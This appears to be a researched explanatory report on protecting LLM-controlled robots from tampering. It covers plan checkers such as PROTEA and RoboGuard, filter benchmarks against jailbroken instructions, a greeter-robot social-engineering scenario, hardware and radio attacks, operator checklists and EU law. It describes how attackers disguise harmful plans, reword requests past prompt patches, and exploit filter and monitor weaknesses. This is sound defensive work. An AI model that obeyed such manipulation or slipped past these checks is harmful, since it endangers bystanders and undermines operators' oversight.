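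People approve requests too easily when a system asks too often. A 2013 study of browser warnings by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that users clicked through between 7% and 70% of them, depending on the browser and the type of warning. Shop staff with a queue of customers may do no better. An employee will probably read the message if the robot asks twice a week, but will learn to press "yes" without reading if it asks forty times a day. Some researchers therefore have the robot ask only when its model is uncertain. This works better against ordinary errors than against attacks, because a jailbroken model can be very confident.

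Approval also takes time, so it works for moving the robot to another room but not for catching a falling cup. Someone can still approve a harmful action that looks ordinary on the handset.

### PROTEA: checking each step against the ones before

A plan checker that looks at one action at a time isn't enough, because a harmful plan can consist of harmless steps. Pouring bleach into a cup, moving the cup and later serving coffee in it are dangerous only in combination. Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *PROTEA*, built a checker for such plans. It uses a language model as the judge and works as follows:

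1. A program removes from the description of the room all objects that the plan doesn't involve.
2. The judge receives the next action, the list of valid actions, the shortened description and the earlier actions, and labels the action malicious or not.
3. If the label is malicious, the robot stops, and the planner can then try again with added constraints.
4. Otherwise, a second call to the model works out how the action would change the room. PROTEA stores the new state and moves on to the next action.

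The judge can use the stored state to determine, several steps later, that the cup contains bleach. In an example from Popular Science, the robot puts someone's medication in a box and then throws the box away.

#### The test plans

Altaweel and colleagues took 750 ordinary household plans from the VirtualHome simulator and wrote 91 harmful behaviours to insert into them. The behaviours covered fire, electrical hazards, property damage, harm to animals, poisoning and the loss of important items. Fifty were overtly harmful, such as putting paper on a stove and switching it on. The other 41 took 6 to 13 actions and caused harm only through their consequences. The harmful actions came one after another in the easy plans, with 2 to 4 harmless steps between them in the medium plans and 5 or more in the hard ones. The researchers ran the finished plans in the simulator to make sure they worked.

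They tried six language models as judges and compared PROTEA with a simple method that gives the judge the whole plan and the full description of the room at once. Two measures describe the results:

precision = harmful plans stopped / all plans stopped

recall = harmful plans stopped / all harmful plans

| Judge | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
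| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.4% | 78.7% | Charted by difficulty | Higher |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.4% | 53.2% | Charted by difficulty | Higher |
| Phi-4 | 90.3% | 50.7% | Charted by difficulty | Higher |

PROTEA helped the three models that had missed the most. With the simple method, these models did worse when the harmful steps were further apart. Removing irrelevant objects alone raised recall by up to about 30% on the medium and hard plans, and tracking each step raised it further.

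For the other three judges, PROTEA was worse than the simple method because it caught about the same share of harmful plans but stopped many more harmless ones. Altaweel and colleagues recommend either method for models that reason step by step, but the simple one did better in their own tests.

Precision also depends on how many of the test plans were harmful. If half were, the share of harmless plans that a judge stops is:

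F = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

GPT-OSS-120B wrongly flags about 3% of harmless plans with the simple method and 28% with PROTEA. For Grok-3-mini, the rate rises from 7% to 43%. A shop robot that makes 200 harmless plans a day would stop wrongly six or seven times a day with the best of these combinations and 85 times with the worst. Nearly every alarm would be false, because real attacks would be far rarer than in the test. Shiqi Zhang, one of PROTEA's developers, called it "reasonably accurate" in Popular Science. That description fits its recall better than its precision.

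#### Where PROTEA fails

Most false alarms came from judging each step strictly on its own. The models flagged a robot for walking towards a bin, switching on one light after switching off another, and throwing away clean towels, which is wasteful but not dangerous.

The judges most often missed the loss of important items such as keys, wallets or phones. PROTEA clearly did better than the simpler methods in this category, but it remained the hardest. Most of the missed plans involved relations between objects or delayed consequences, such as when the robot puts a spoon in a bowl and then the bowl in a microwave. Errors in the stored state of the room caused some mistakes.

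The step-by-step method is slow. It averaged more than 20 model calls per plan and took from 25 seconds with GPT-4o-mini to 204 seconds with Grok-3-mini. The calls cost less than a cent per plan, but a three-minute wait is too long for simple customer requests such as fetching a leaflet.

PROTEA also depends on a trustworthy judge and a correct description of the room, so an attacker who tampers with either can get a harmful plan accepted. In its physical demonstration, a robot arm on a wheeled base threw a medicine container in the bin. This showed that the robot could carry out a plan from the test set, but not that PROTEA would stop it.

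### Other plan checkers and physical robots

Liu and colleagues list physical-robot tests for three other plan checkers from 2025 and 2026, but only simulation tests for PROTEA and SafePlan. SafePlan screens the request and checks the plan against conditions that must hold before, during and after the plan runs.

- RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues introduced in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), uses one language-model call to turn general safety rules into formal logic for the current room. Ordinary code then checks the plan against that logic. A rule for a greeter could be □(inside the marked area), where □ means "at every moment".
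- RoboSafe, according to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), reviews recent actions and predicts risks from a memory of safety knowledge. From these it writes small tests that code can run.
- SafeGate attaches a contract to each task, with conditions for starting, conditions that must stay true and reasons to abort. A program checks them before the robot moves.

RoboSafe is closest to PROTEA because both use the robot's recent history. RoboGuard relies more on human-written rules, so its decisions are easier to explain, but it can't enforce a rule that nobody wrote.

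Developers tested these safety filters in different settings, so the success rates they report are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues ran RoboGuard, RoboSafe and four other filters on the same simulated household robot, with GPT-4o as the planner. They used 300 dangerous instructions, each disguised by five jailbreak methods, and 300 safe ones. They didn't test PROTEA or SafeGate.

| Filter | Attacks with no intervention | Attacks that caused the harm | Time added per safe task |
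|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 47.7% | None |
| RoboSafe | 7.2% | 5.8% | 22.8 seconds |
| MADRA, a debate between several models | 22.1% | 13.4% | 9.7 seconds |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text only, before planning | 40.0% | 20.1% | Under 1 second |
| RoboGuard | 82.1% | 23.9% | 7.6 seconds |

RoboSafe stopped the most attacks, but it also blocked 91% of the safe instructions. The robot completed only 11% of its ordinary tasks with RoboSafe, compared with 65% without a filter. RoboGuard rarely seemed to intervene, yet it halved the harm. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its replanning, so they presumably counted an attack as having passed the filter if the robot continued with a revised plan.

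Llama Guard ranked first on an average of protection, usefulness and speed, although two in five attacks got past it. An operator whose robot carries hot drinks would have reason to weight protection more heavily than one whose robot only waves.

Text filters also don't check whether an action fits the robot's joints, its hardware limits or the space around it, as Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From bits to atoms*. Liu and colleagues suggest fast geometric checks on every movement, with a slower language model reviewing the plan less often.

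### How many defences have faced a real robot or a prepared attacker?

Liu and colleagues' survey lists the test environment of 61 defences published up to August 2026. Sixteen entries mention a real robot or real-world trials, and 33 mention only simulation. The other 12 are less definite, such as "physical tests" or "robot experiments", so between 16 and 28 of the defences were tested on hardware. Some of the 16 were tested on wheeled robots or arms, and some address accidental failures instead of attacks.

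Most of the defences also act late in the request's path. Of the 61, 46 protect the interface where plans become actions, while only 8 cover users' instructions, 5 cover text and objects in the surroundings, and 2 cover memory. One defence can count in several groups.

The survey doesn't record whether the attacker knew the defence, but the individual studies suggest that tests with such an attacker are uncommon. According to Chepuri and Srivastava, RoboGuard's developers tried attacks that adapt to the defence, and Dorzhiev did the same with his own firewall. But Wang and colleagues' automated attacks searched for wording that worked on the planning model, not on the filter in front of it, and PROTEA's judges all received the same prepared plans. An attacker who could submit a plan repeatedly and learn which steps triggered an alarm would probably do better than these tests suggest.

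Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, studied how attackers can exploit a robot's obedience to safety instructions. Someone who keeps shouting false warnings may stop the robot from moving. A filter that halts the robot whenever there is any doubt makes this easier. A test that counts only blocked attacks would miss the problem, because a robot that never moves would get a perfect score.

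### A greeter asked to leave its post

Suppose a shop's greeter may move only inside a marked area at the entrance. A visitor asks it to come to the car park and adds that the manager has agreed. If the shop had installed every defence, they would respond as follows:

| Defence | Response |
|---|---|
| Push-to-talk button on the robot | The visitor presses it, and the request goes through |
| Speaker verification | It probably finds no match, so the speaker keeps a visitor's permissions |
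| Source labels | The claim about the manager counts as visitor speech and can't change the area |
| Language model | It may refuse, or it may call the walking function |
| Permitted actions | The code rejects any destination outside the area |
| Approval by staff | An employee sees the request only if the shop allows exceptions |
| PROTEA | It would probably accept, since a walk to the car park fits none of its harm categories |
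| RoboGuard | It would reject the plan if the shop had written a rule about the area |

The permitted-action list blocks any action that isn't on it, whatever the model answers. Without it, the shop would depend on the model refusing, or on somebody having written the right rule for a plan checker. A checker that looks only for physical danger may approve a walk that results in theft.

The visitor could instead ask the robot to tell everyone at the door that the shop has closed. The robot would stay in its area and use only its permission to speak. Nothing in the table would reliably stop this, except perhaps the model refusing the request, and an employee would have to overhear the robot to notice. The shop could limit the greeter to prepared sentences about opening hours and products, but would lose the open conversation that many operators want.

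None of these defences stops someone who steers the robot with its controller or sends commands straight to the middleware.

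## How can operators protect the hardware, radios and software?

An operator can keep most strangers away from a robot's sockets, controller and network with cheap measures such as locked storage and a separate Wi-Fi network. Only the maker can fix flaws in the robot's programs and radios, or block altered firmware from running on it. Until then, the operator can keep the robot switched on for less time and let fewer people near it.

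| Attack | What the maker can do | What the operator can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Altered firmware | Secure boot, signed updates | Let nobody be alone with the robot |
| Takeover over Bluetooth | A separate key for each robot, a corrected set-up program | Switch the robot off outside opening hours |
| Steering a G1 over its LoRa radio | New radio hardware | Keep an employee near the power button |
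| Commands over Wi-Fi or cable | Login checks, authenticated middleware | Separate network, covered sockets |
| Speech that runs commands on the robot | Remove the function, patch the prompt | Disable the built-in agent, if the settings allow it |
| Misuse of the controller or power button | Little, because both have to work | Lock the controller away, supervise |

### What only the maker can do

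#### Secure boot and signed updates

Both measures rest on a digital signature. The maker signs a short fingerprint h(m) of the software m, and the robot checks the signature:

σ = Sign(secret key, h(m))

accept m only if Verify(public key, h(m), σ) = true

Changing even one byte of the software changes its fingerprint, so the old signature no longer matches, and nobody can make a valid new one without the secret key. An update program checks the signature when a package arrives. Secure boot checks signatures every time the robot starts. Unchangeable code in the processor checks the first program, which checks the next, and so on up to the core of the operating system.

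An intruder who could replace the public key could sign their own software, so makers store the key, or its fingerprint, in fuses on the processor that they can set only once. Surve and colleagues give Nvidia's Jetson computers as an example. The G1 EDU's development computer is a Jetson, but secure boot does not protect it until someone sets the fuses.

Signed updates and secure boot check software at different times. Signed updates don't detect an intruder who already has root access and edits files directly. Basic secure boot may miss this too, because it often checks only the first programs to run at startup. Linux can extend the check to individual programs and settings, and Surve and colleagues suggest using this to lock the values that govern a robot's balance and joints.

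According to AHA!, Unitree's update packages contain a checksum. A checksum can detect a damaged download, but it cannot replace a signature because anyone who deliberately alters a package can calculate a new checksum.

Signed software can still be flawed or malicious. An intruder could install an old, genuine version with a known weakness unless the robot blocks downgrades. Someone who broke into the maker's systems could also get malicious software signed, and every robot would accept it.

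#### A separate key for each robot

If a thousand robots share one key, a person who takes one robot apart can attack them all, whereas if each robot has its own key, the same work gives access to only one. UniPwn depended on a shared key, and the later UniBLEed attack had to obtain a key for each target.

The keys must be random or depend on a secret that stays with the maker. If the firmware calculates each key from the serial number alone, anyone who reads the firmware can calculate every robot's key. The maker also has to control who can request a key, and must replace the key when the robot changes hands so that a former renter can't keep using the old one.

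#### Authenticated middleware

ROS 2 has security features, known as SROS2, that give each program a certificate and encrypt its messages. A permission file lists the data streams each program may read or publish. A laptop that someone plugs into the robot's network has no certificate, so the motor controller ignores its commands.

Certificates alone would not have fixed the G1 flaw that INCIBE lists as CVE-2026-76639. The unguarded bridge between the phone app and the middleware belongs to the robot, so it would have had a valid certificate, and the other programs would have accepted whatever it forwarded. The bridge itself has to check the sender. A strict permission file would add a second barrier by preventing the bridge from restarting other programs.

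Researchers have found that an attacker can record encrypted DDS messages and replay them later, according to Surve and colleagues, and an intruder with root access can read the certificates. The operator of a home-built ROS 2 robot can switch on DDS's security features, but the operator of a G1 can't add them to the motion computer because Unitree keeps it closed.

#### Prompt patches

When a maker learns of a sentence that jailbreaks its agent, it can add an instruction to the system prompt or block that wording. If the language model runs in a data centre, the change can reach every robot within hours, without new firmware. The fix may not last, because another visitor can rephrase the request, just as one unlisted synonym got past Dorzhiev's filter every time. Removing the dangerous function from the agent is more reliable but may require a firmware update. An operator who wrote the agent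 can make either change without the maker.

### What an operator can do

#### Install updates quickly

*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites an analysis of 3,549 software flaws with working attacks. The median time to an attack was 771 days in 2018, 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. These figures cover software in general and exclude unexploited flaws, so they don't predict what happens after a typical robot flaw becomes public. But an operator who installs updates once a quarter can't assume that attackers need more than three months.

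An update can also change the emergency-stop combination, as one did on the G1, so staff should test the stop after every update, with the robot in its support frame.

If no fix exists, the operator may have to withdraw the robot. Recorded Future, which sells threat monitoring, recommends writing a plan for "emergency robot removal" and working out the cost of the downtime in advance. Its example is a munitions factory with 100 robots. The advice also applies to a hospital that relies on three, but a shop with one greeter robot needs only someone who is allowed to switch it off.

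#### Switch off radios and take out the battery

CraftedSignal (2026), a feed of security warnings, advises owners of the G1 EDU to disable Bluetooth if they don't need it, but doesn't explain how. The G1's supervising program restarts services that the owner shuts down, so the change may require root access or a setting that only Unitree can add. Disabling the radio that links the handheld controller to the robot would be a mistake, because the controller's stop command uses that link.

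Switching the whole robot off turns off all its radios. A robot left on day and night is exposed for 168 hours a week. A shop that opens for 60 hours a week can cut that exposure by 64% by switching the robot off whenever the shop is closed, which covers all the hours without staff. On a G1, an employee can seat the robot, shut it down, remove the quick-release battery and lock the battery in a separate cupboard. An intruder could still open the chest cover at night, but couldn't start the robot without another battery.

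During opening hours, distance offers little protection, because Bluetooth can reach the next shop or the pavement. CraftedSignal suggests checking the logs for unusual Bluetooth connections and for repeated crashes, since an attack on a memory error often fails a few times before it works. An intruder with root access can delete the logs, so it helps if the robot sends copies to another computer.

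#### Give the robot its own network

A separate network has its own name and password, and the router controls what passes between it and everything else. A good set-up blocks connections from the guest Wi-Fi and the internet to the robot, and from the robot to the tills and office computers. This would have stopped a stranger on the guest Wi-Fi from rewriting the Reachy Mini's personality. It also limits the damage if somebody steals the robot, because the only Wi-Fi password stored in it is for a network with no other devices.

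Surve and colleagues report that researchers scanning the internet for robots found more than 100 systems running ROS that anyone could reach. Blocking incoming connections would have hidden them, but it doesn't block connections that the robot itself starts. In 2025, researchers found an undocumented remote-access service in Unitree's Go1 robot dog. Recorded Future writes that outsiders could use it to locate robots and view their cameras, and could take full control if the owner hadn't changed the default password. To prevent this, the router must also allow outgoing connections only to the servers the robot needs.

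Operators need some trial and error to find out which servers the robot needs, because Unitree encrypts the list in the robot. They can block everything, then allow one address at a time until the functions they want work again. Blocking the chat server disables conversation, and blocking the update server stops updates.

Operators can also check the router to see when a robot sends more data than usual. Live video needs hundreds of times the traffic that Mayoral-Vilches recorded from his G1, so an overnight video upload would be easy to spot. Stolen text or passwords are small enough that they could go unnoticed.

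None of this covers the G1's own access point and network sockets, which bypass the operator's router.

#### Cover the sockets and lock up the controller

Locking away the controller and any phone or tablet that runs the robot's app stops visitors from picking them up, but it doesn't stop someone from exploiting the G1's LoRa flaw with their own radio. The operator should also check the app now and then for controllers that nobody recognises.

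Operators can keep people out of the sockets at the back of the neck with a screwed-on plate or a lockable plug that doesn't block the airflow. They can also put numbered seals across the chest cover and sockets. A broken seal shows that somebody opened the robot, but seals don't keep anyone out, and they work only if staff record and check the numbers. When a robot is rented, the rental company and the customer can photograph the seals at each handover, which gives the next customer some evidence of whether the previous one opened it.

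Makers can build in stronger protection, such as the mesh of fine wires around a circuit board that Surve and colleagues describe. Drilling or cutting breaks a wire, which changes the resistance and makes the device shut down.

#### Supervise and restrict hours

An employee who can see and hear the robot will notice a visitor pressing buttons, plugging in a cable or arguing with the robot at length, but probably won't notice a Bluetooth attack from a phone in a visitor's pocket. Supervision therefore helps mainly against hands-on tampering that takes little skill. An operator without enough staff to watch the robot all day can limit its hours to times when someone is free to do so.

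Staff also need rules for responding to a robot's requests. In an experiment that Surve and colleagues cite, a Pepper robot persuaded every participant to plug in an unknown USB device and entered secure areas by following people through the door. An attacker who controls what a robot says could use it to ask an employee for a password. Employees should refuse such requests and check with a colleague.

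#### Clean up after suspected tampering

The robot's own screen may be unreliable after an intrusion. Researchers who altered the program of an industrial arm from ABB changed its movements while the status display looked normal. An operator who suspects that somebody had root access should take these steps:

1. Switch the robot off and disconnect it from the network.
2. Save the router's records and photograph the seals before anyone repairs anything.
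3. Ask the maker to reinstall the firmware from a trusted copy, without relying on the robot's own update menu.
4. Change every password the robot stored, including those for Wi-Fi, the app and online services. Remove unknown controllers, restore the system prompt and clear the agent's memory.
5. Ask the maker to replace the key that identifies the robot to its servers, since a copy would still work after the reinstallation.

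On a robot with unsigned firmware, the operator has to trust whoever supplied the copy.

### The emergency stop

A stop can either cut motor power at once or first bring the machine to a safe position. Cutting power at once suits a robot arm bolted to the floor, whose brakes hold it in place. A standing humanoid would fall, so the G1's emergency stop lets it sink slowly.

How the stop signal reaches the robot matters as much. After a software takeover, the G1's controller may not respond and the power button may be the only way left to stop the robot, so staff should know where both are and practise using them.

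Boston Dynamics' developer guide for its robot dog Spot says that the robot sits down and cuts its motor power if the controlling device stops sending it signals. This protects people if the connection fails, but it also lets someone stop the robot by jamming the radio.

Visitors can misuse any emergency stop button that staff can reach quickly. Hiding the button or putting it under a locked cover would keep pranksters away but delay staff by seconds in a real emergency. An unwanted stop usually takes a minute or two to recover from, while a delayed one could lead to an injury, so the button should stay within reach. Operators can reduce the harm from misuse by keeping people out of the area where the robot could fall and letting only staff restart it.

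The size of that area depends on the robot's height, because a G1 that falls without bending reaches about 1.27 metres from its feet, and further with its arms raised. In its October 2026 video for the H2-X, which is based on a humanoid 1.8 metres tall, Unitree tells customers to stay at least two to three metres away while the robot is in action, according to ETV Bharat's *Unitree's New 'Kung Fu Robot' Wants To Protect Users From Danger* (2026). A greeter that shakes hands can't keep that distance, but its operator can let visitors approach only while it is standing still and an employee is beside it.

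Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Not an Accident* that collision filters, which adjust a robot's movements to keep it from hitting things, do not protect sufficiently against a hostile person who can give the robot tasks. Feng and colleagues argue for hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands, in addition to software checks. One example would be a limit on joint speed inside the motor electronics, which only the maker can build in.

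### What makers say about their own practice

Unitree has published the most about tampering, largely because researchers have examined its robots the most. But its announcements do little to help operators decide whether a particular robot is safe. Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* reports that the company announced fixes for UniPwn in September 2025. At that point, no update had closed the flaw. After the UniBLEed disclosure, The Hacker News couldn't find a fixed version in any Unitree guidance it could access. Operators need a list of each flaw, the models it affects and the first version that fixes it.

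The H2-X video also ends with a warning against dangerous modifications and unauthorised use. The warning may discourage a customer or help Unitree in a dispute, but it doesn't prevent anyone from modifying the robot or using it without authorisation.

According to Boston Dynamics' guide for Spot, programs log in with a username and password over an encrypted connection, and only one program can control the motors at a time. Each robot has its own credentials, so the fleet doesn't share a password, but they are printed on a label inside the battery compartment. A visitor who removes the battery can read the label, so the owner should change the credentials. Access may work differently on Atlas, the company's humanoid.

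Other makers' best-known statements deal mainly with accidents and privacy:

- Agility Robotics has kept its Digit humanoid in work areas separated from people. In 2025 it announced a dedicated safety controller and emergency-stop buttons.
- Figure opened a humanoid safety centre in January 2025 to test balance, the detection of people and pets, and navigation.
- 1X, which makes the NEO home robot, has said that its remote workers can take control only with the owner's approval, and that owners can set areas the robot must not enter.

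Agility's barriers also keep out most of the attackers in the table above, although that wasn't their main purpose. 1X's approval rule limits the company's staff, and protects against outsiders only if the software enforces it for everyone.

Venues seem to publish little about how they guard their robots. They have a reason to keep some details private, since a list of unlocked cupboards and unsupervised hours would help an intruder. They could safely post rules for visitors, such as a minimum distance or a ban on touching, on a sign beside the robot.

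A buyer has the most influence before paying, and an evasive answer to a security question is a reason to choose another robot. Recorded Future suggests asking makers what data the robot collects, where that data goes, how they manage updates, and whether the robot contains built-in keys. Operators could also ask whether it rejects unsigned firmware and what happens to its key when it is resold.

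### Scores for three platforms

Surve and colleagues tried to compare the security of humanoids with a single number. Their 2025 review lists 39 attacks and 35 defences. For each robot, they leave out the attacks that don't apply, then calculate:

ωᵢ = likelihoodᵢ × impactᵢ

εᵢⱼ = γᵢⱼ × μⱼ

κᵢ = 1 − (1 − εᵢ₁)(1 − εᵢ₂) … (1 − εᵢ₃₅)

score = 100 × Σ ωᵢκᵢ / Σ ωᵢ

The weight ωᵢ is how serious attack i is. γᵢⱼ is how well defence j works against that attack in principle, and μⱼ is how fully the robot implements the defence, both from 0 to 1. Their product ε is the protection that defence gives, and κᵢ is the protection from all the defences together.

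| Robot | Score | Strongest area | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 79.5% ± 3.2 | Decision-making | Flawed reward goals, interference with the timing of its programs |
| G1 EDU | 48.9% ± 4.1 | Applications | Unauthorised access to its interfaces, changes to running software, attacks on its models |
| Pepper | 39.9% ± 2.8 | Applications | Replayed messages, overload, memory errors |

The researchers assumed a standard deployment and worked from public datasheets and documentation, without attacking the robots. A maker that documents its defences well may therefore score higher than one with equally good defences and poor documentation. The margins come from running the calculation 1,000 times with the inputs varied by up to 25%. They show how sensitive the result is to the researchers' estimates, but they don't account for flaws missing from the documents.

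The formula also treats defences as independent, so three defences that each give 25% protection combine to 58%. But an intruder with root access might switch off all three at once, which would leave almost no protection.

The list of attacks does not include Bluetooth provisioning, the route that gave researchers root access to the G1. It does include related general problems, such as interfaces without a login, which the researchers count among the G1 EDU's main weaknesses. They place those interfaces in the application layer, which is stronger than the robot's other layers but not necessarily secure.

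Surve and colleagues warn against using the scores as a ranking. A simple robot may score higher only because it lacks the parts that people attack, and Digit, the G1 and Pepper differ widely in abilities and workplaces. The scores are more useful for finding one robot's weak areas. They also show that the physical layer is weak across platforms, which operators can partly offset with locks, seals and supervision.

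### The Robot Immune System

Some companies sell software that monitors a robot for intruders. One example is the Robot Immune System, which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute to Alias Robotics. It combines a firewall, stricter settings and protected logs with an AI agent that looks for and responds to attacks.

*Certifying Ghosts*, by Mayoral-Vilches, who works for Alias, reports tests on a Unitree G1 and a Hookii robotic lawn mower. An AI agent attacked each robot, first without the product's protection and then with it. The tests measured the share of its attack goals that the agent completed.

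| Result | Unitree G1 | Hookii mower |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the product | 79% | 75% |
| Success with the product | 14% | 8% |
| Time to detect the intrusion | Under 8 seconds | Under 12 seconds |
| Control that the attacker gained despite the product | No root access or remote steering | No override of safety functions or boundaries |
| State of the robot afterwards | Still working | Stopped safely |

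These are large reductions, but the company that sells the product ran the tests. The paper's account of the tests doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't tell how much of the difference is chance. The paper also describes the timings as illustrative. The G1 attack used UniPwn, which Unitree has probably repaired on newer firmware, so the result doesn't show how the product would handle UniBLEed or an attack its developers had never seen. An independent team would need to repeat the tests with attacks it chose itself.

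One of the product's responses on the G1 was to change the shared encryption keys. That makes sense if a key has been stolen, but the owner's phone app would also need the new key, and the paper doesn't explain how the app would get it.

Reaction time limits what a monitoring program can stop. Surve and colleagues cite a similar system, tested on the wheeled service robot TIAGo, that blocked unauthorised commands after about 0.8 to 1.2 seconds. A G1 walking at top speed covers roughly two metres in that time. A humanoid's balance control runs in steps of less than 10 milliseconds, so a slower monitor can't prevent a fall caused by a single bad command. It has a better chance of stopping an intrusion with several stages, because the attacker needs time to reach the motors.

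Mayoral-Vilches argued in 2025 that defensive AI is the only workable answer to attacks by AI, because people react too slowly. That may be true of an attack already under way, but measures such as locking the battery in a cupboard don't depend on reaction speed. He also acknowledges that a defensive agent gives attackers something new to attack, that people still have to supervise it, and that requiring one has a cost. For a venue with one robot, a defensive agent makes most sense after the simpler measures are in place.

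### A checklist for a venue with one robot

Nobody has measured how much each defence reduces risk, so the order below is a judgement. It assumes a robot like the G1 that meets the public during the day, and it starts with quick defences against easy attacks.

1. Lock away the controller and any phone or tablet with the robot's app when staff aren't using them.
2. At closing time, seat the robot, switch it off, remove the battery and lock it up separately.
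3. Change every default password, including the one on the development computer.
4. Install the latest firmware from the maker, then test the emergency stop.
5. Put the robot on its own Wi-Fi network, with no access from the guest network or to the tills.
6. Teach staff the stop combination and the position of the power button, and have them practise both.
7. Mark a clear area around the robot that is wider than the robot is tall.
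8. Cover the sockets, seal the chest cover and check the seal numbers each morning.
9. Write down who decides to withdraw the robot, whom to call at the maker, and which passwords to change.
10. Keep an employee within sight of the robot whenever it is on, or shorten its hours until that is possible.

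## What do laws and standards require of makers and operators?

Most legal duties about tampering fall on makers, and the European Union has the most detailed ones. Since September 2026, makers there have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. From 20 January 2027, new machines must protect their safety software and keep evidence of changes to it. The main cybersecurity duties take effect on 11 December 2027. Operators have few duties specific to robots, but they must already follow general law on workplaces and personal data.

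### Reporting exploited flaws in the EU

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. A humanoid with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth fits that description. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists the deadlines that have applied since 11 September 2026:

- an early warning within 24 hours of learning about an exploited flaw or a severe security incident;
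- a full notification within 72 hours;
- a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a flaw, or within a month for an incident.

The maker files each report once, on a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Markovic confirmed in September that the platform was running (*ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026). The report goes to the incident response team of the country where the maker has its main establishment, and that team passes it to the other countries where the product is on sale. If a maker has no base in the EU, the Act requires the report to go to the team in the country of its authorised representative or, failing that, its importer, distributor or users, in that order.

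A flaw becomes reportable only when there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it maliciously, without the system owner's permission. Mondaq's legal briefing *Ready, respond, report* notes that finding a new flaw doesn't trigger the duty by itself. UniPwn and UniBLEed would therefore probably not have been reportable when their discoverers published them, because the known attacks were on robots that researchers controlled. "Severe incident" is a separate category that includes, for example, an intruder taking over the channel through which a maker releases its updates.

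The 24 hours start when the maker is reasonably certain that something reportable has happened. A customer's report can provide that certainty, so an operator who sends router records and photographs of broken seals to the maker may cause the 24 hours to begin. The maker must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. Operators of Unitree robots have mostly had to learn about flaws from researchers and the press, so this notice may help them more than the report to the authorities.

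These duties also cover robots sold before September 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard writes that, under guidance the Commission published in July 2026, makers must keep reporting even after they stop supporting a product. They don't have to search their old products for attacks they don't know about. The reports might eventually supply some of the missing incident statistics, although ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a confidential system.

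### What December 2027 adds

From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to assess a product's security risks, keep a list of its software components, fix flaws without delay and distribute updates securely. It also forbids selling a product with known exploitable flaws, although the maker's risk assessment affects how that rule applies. These duties last for a support period that the maker declares, normally at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. A maker that still shipped unsigned firmware packages would struggle to meet the rule on secure updates.

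Robots that reach the EU market before that date are exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. The date applies to each individual robot, so two identical G1s sold a month apart could have different legal protection. A shop that buys one in December 2026 can expect its maker to report exploited flaws, but the Act doesn't oblige the maker to repair them, so the shop needs a promise of updates in its contract. National market surveillance authorities will enforce the Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*.

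### The Machinery Regulation and evidence of tampering

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Sellers may continue to supply robots that were lawfully on the market before that date. Politis' *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* reports that Cyprus's labour inspectorate has announced 14 January, but the date in the official text is 20 January.

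The regulation has a section called "Protection against corruption", where corruption means damage to software or data. It requires the following of a new machine:

- Connecting another device, by cable or remotely, must not create a hazard.
- Software, data and connecting hardware that matter for safety need adequate protection against accidental and intentional changes.
- The machine must be able to show, at any time and in an easily accessible form, which software it needs to run safely.
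- It must collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, legitimate or not.

The last two would help a renter find out what the previous customer did to the robot. But the regulation doesn't require the evidence to survive an intruder with root access. The word "adequately" also leaves the method to the maker, so the regulation doesn't mention secure boot or signed updates.

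A neighbouring section requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to cause a hazard. After UniPwn, a maker could hardly call a Bluetooth takeover unforeseeable. The machine must also keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years. The log serves only to prove compliance when a national authority asks for it, so this clause gives operators no right to read it when they investigate an incident.

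Two more rules are relevant to attacks described earlier. The emergency stop must work at all times and in every mode, and nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received a stop command. A new robot that ignored its controller after a takeover, as Qu's did in front of a reporter, would be hard to defend under these requirements if the controller was its emergency stop. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy must not act beyond their defined task and movement space. A greeter robot that a visitor could persuade to go to the car park would seem to break that rule, but it is unclear whether a language model that doesn't learn in service counts as self-evolving.

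#### Who checks, and what falls outside

The maker usually assesses its own machine's compliance. An outside body must take part if machine learning that evolves performs a safety function, or if the machine is of another listed type. Following a European standard makes compliance easier to show. IBF Solutions, a consultancy for product safety marking, describes EN 50742 as the standard written for the two sections on corruption and control systems. Following it creates a legal presumption of compliance only once the EU has published its reference in the Official Journal.

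The regulation excludes machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, specific equipment for amusement parks, and machines specially built for military or police purposes. A general-purpose G1 doesn't obviously become exempt just because a university buys it. The regulation also excludes machines intended to move performers during a show, but this probably doesn't cover a dancing humanoid, which is itself the performer. At a trade fair, exhibitors may show a machine that doesn't comply if a visible sign says it doesn't, and they must protect people during demonstrations.

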